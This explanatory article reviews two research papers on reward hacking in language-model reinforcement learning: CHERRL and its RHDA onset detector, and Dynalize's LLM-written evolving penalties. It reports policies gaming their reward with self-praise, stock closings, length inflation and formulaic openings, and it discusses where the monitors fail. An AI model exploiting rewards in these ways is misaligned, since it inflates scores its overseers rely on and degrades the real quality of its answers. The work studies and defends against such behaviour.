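To test how well detectors find the start of an exploit, researchers need runs where they know roughly when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment built for this purpose. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and another adds 0.5 points if the answer has a planted feature, such as self-praise. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see how much of the reward comes from the feature.

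The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health prompts, with one planted feature per run. The model learned the exploit in six of eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step where the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers both passed their thresholds. To reduce the effect of any one choice, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

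Fixed text rules measured how often the feature appeared. The rule for a three-part format, for instance, matches exactly three section headers and similar structures, but excludes plain lists of three bullets because they occur naturally.

The detectors had access to neither these rules nor the separate scores. The researchers compared their own detector, RHDA, with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. RHDA is a language-model agent that can search the training log and run calculations on it. The table gives the training step at which each detector placed the onset.

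| Planted feature | Reference | RHDA | Claude Code (Opus) | Claude Code (Haiku) | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closings, health | 68 | 75 | 90 | 101 | missed |
| "Feel free" closings, health | 91 | 86 | 110 | 100 | missed |
| "Empower" wording, instructions | 116 | 132 | 151 | 150 | 169 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 121 | 331 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | 450 | 158 | missed |
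| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 470 | 490 | 332 |

RHDA's onset estimate was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. It was 82 steps late on the three-part format, which spread gradually (with other thresholds, that onset was as late as step 443). A search cost about five cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

These results don't show that RHDA would have flagged the exploit at those steps during training. It ran after training had finished, with the whole log available, so it could identify the exploit in late answers and trace it back. A live monitor would have less time, because the "feel free" closing went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps.

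The two most premature reports were based on surface features. In the health run with self-praise, Claude Code with Haiku reported length inflation at step 158, about 300 steps before the planted exploit took hold. In the format run, Claude Code with Opus reported padding with Markdown structure 180 steps too early. Length and formatting can change during training for many reasons, and neither change was the exploit under test.

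RHDA can also date an exploit correctly but explain it wrongly. With a different underlying model, it dated the self-praise in the health run to within one step but misidentified it as a format template. A developer who responded with a formatting penalty would not have addressed the self-praise.

Wang, Hao and colleagues don't test a fixed surface rule as a detector. Rules written for the planted features would have an unfair advantage in such a test, because such rules helped set the reference dates. A better test would use a general list of rules covering length, markdown, repetition and stock phrases, and count how many of the six exploits they caught and how many false alarms they raised.

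### Penalties written during training

A fixed list covers only the exploits its authors thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model extend the list while training continues. Their method, Dynalize, works like this:

1. Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores. It looks for faults in the answers that scored above average for their prompt.
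2. It can propose one new penalty, described in a sentence or two, if it finds the fault in answers to at least two prompts. Another check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones.
3. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list. Each match takes 0.5 points off the reward.
4. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

The researchers trained a Qwen model for 200 steps on counseling conversations and, separately, on short stories. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while benchmark scores eventually fell. Over the last 50 steps, the counseling policy trained this way averaged 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.84 with Dynalize. The story policy averaged 56.0 out of 100, compared with 60.8 with Dynalize.

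GLM 5.2 also scored the benchmarks, but scores from two other judges showed similar gains in counseling. No people rated the answers. The largest counseling gain was on a criterion that, much like the penalties, marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure, though scores on the other four criteria also improved.

A fixed rule could have approximated some of the penalties:

| Penalized behavior | Step added | Possible fixed rule |
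|---|---|---|
| Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" | 47 | List of opening words |
| Asking two or more questions in one reply | 37 | Count of question marks |
| Putting dashes between nearly every clause | 152 | Dashes per sentence |
| Writing a story of well over 2,000 words with added scenes or epilogues | 25 | Word count, which ignores the plot |
| Telling patients what they have realized before they say so | 5 | None |
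| Having a villain give in after one short speech | 95 | None |

The model had some help finding the simpler patterns, because its instructions name length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical exploits. The last two rows are better evidence of what the model adds, because the patterns in them depend on meaning.

Dynalize also reacts late, because a behavior has to appear in several answers before the model can propose a penalty. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covered that opening. A word list that included "Okay" could have penalized it from the start.

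By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The word is harmless in any single story, and the model that applies the penalties is given one answer at a time. Comparing word frequencies with the starting model's would have revealed the change, as it would have for the repeated "Unfortunately" openings.

Dynalize takes far more computation than a surface rule. Code can check thousands of answers for question marks almost instantly, while a 200-step Dynalize run with 512 answers per step needs a language model to check about 102,400 answers, plus about 40 rounds of proposals. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't report how much it adds. They also don't compare Dynalize with a fixed rule list or measure the precision of its penalties against human labels.

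Precision could be a problem. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counseling penalties target unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. If three were active at once, one such explanation could lower the score by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. Another penalty covers disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which a patient may need to hear before correcting a counselor.

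The researchers also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty and the preferred reply triggered none, then trained a new policy without Dynalize. The new policy's benchmark score still rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing.

Running Dynalize with the retrained reward model turned up mostly different penalties, although stacked questions and long restatements appeared again. One new penalty was for replies that were too short, such as ending a conversation with just "Night."
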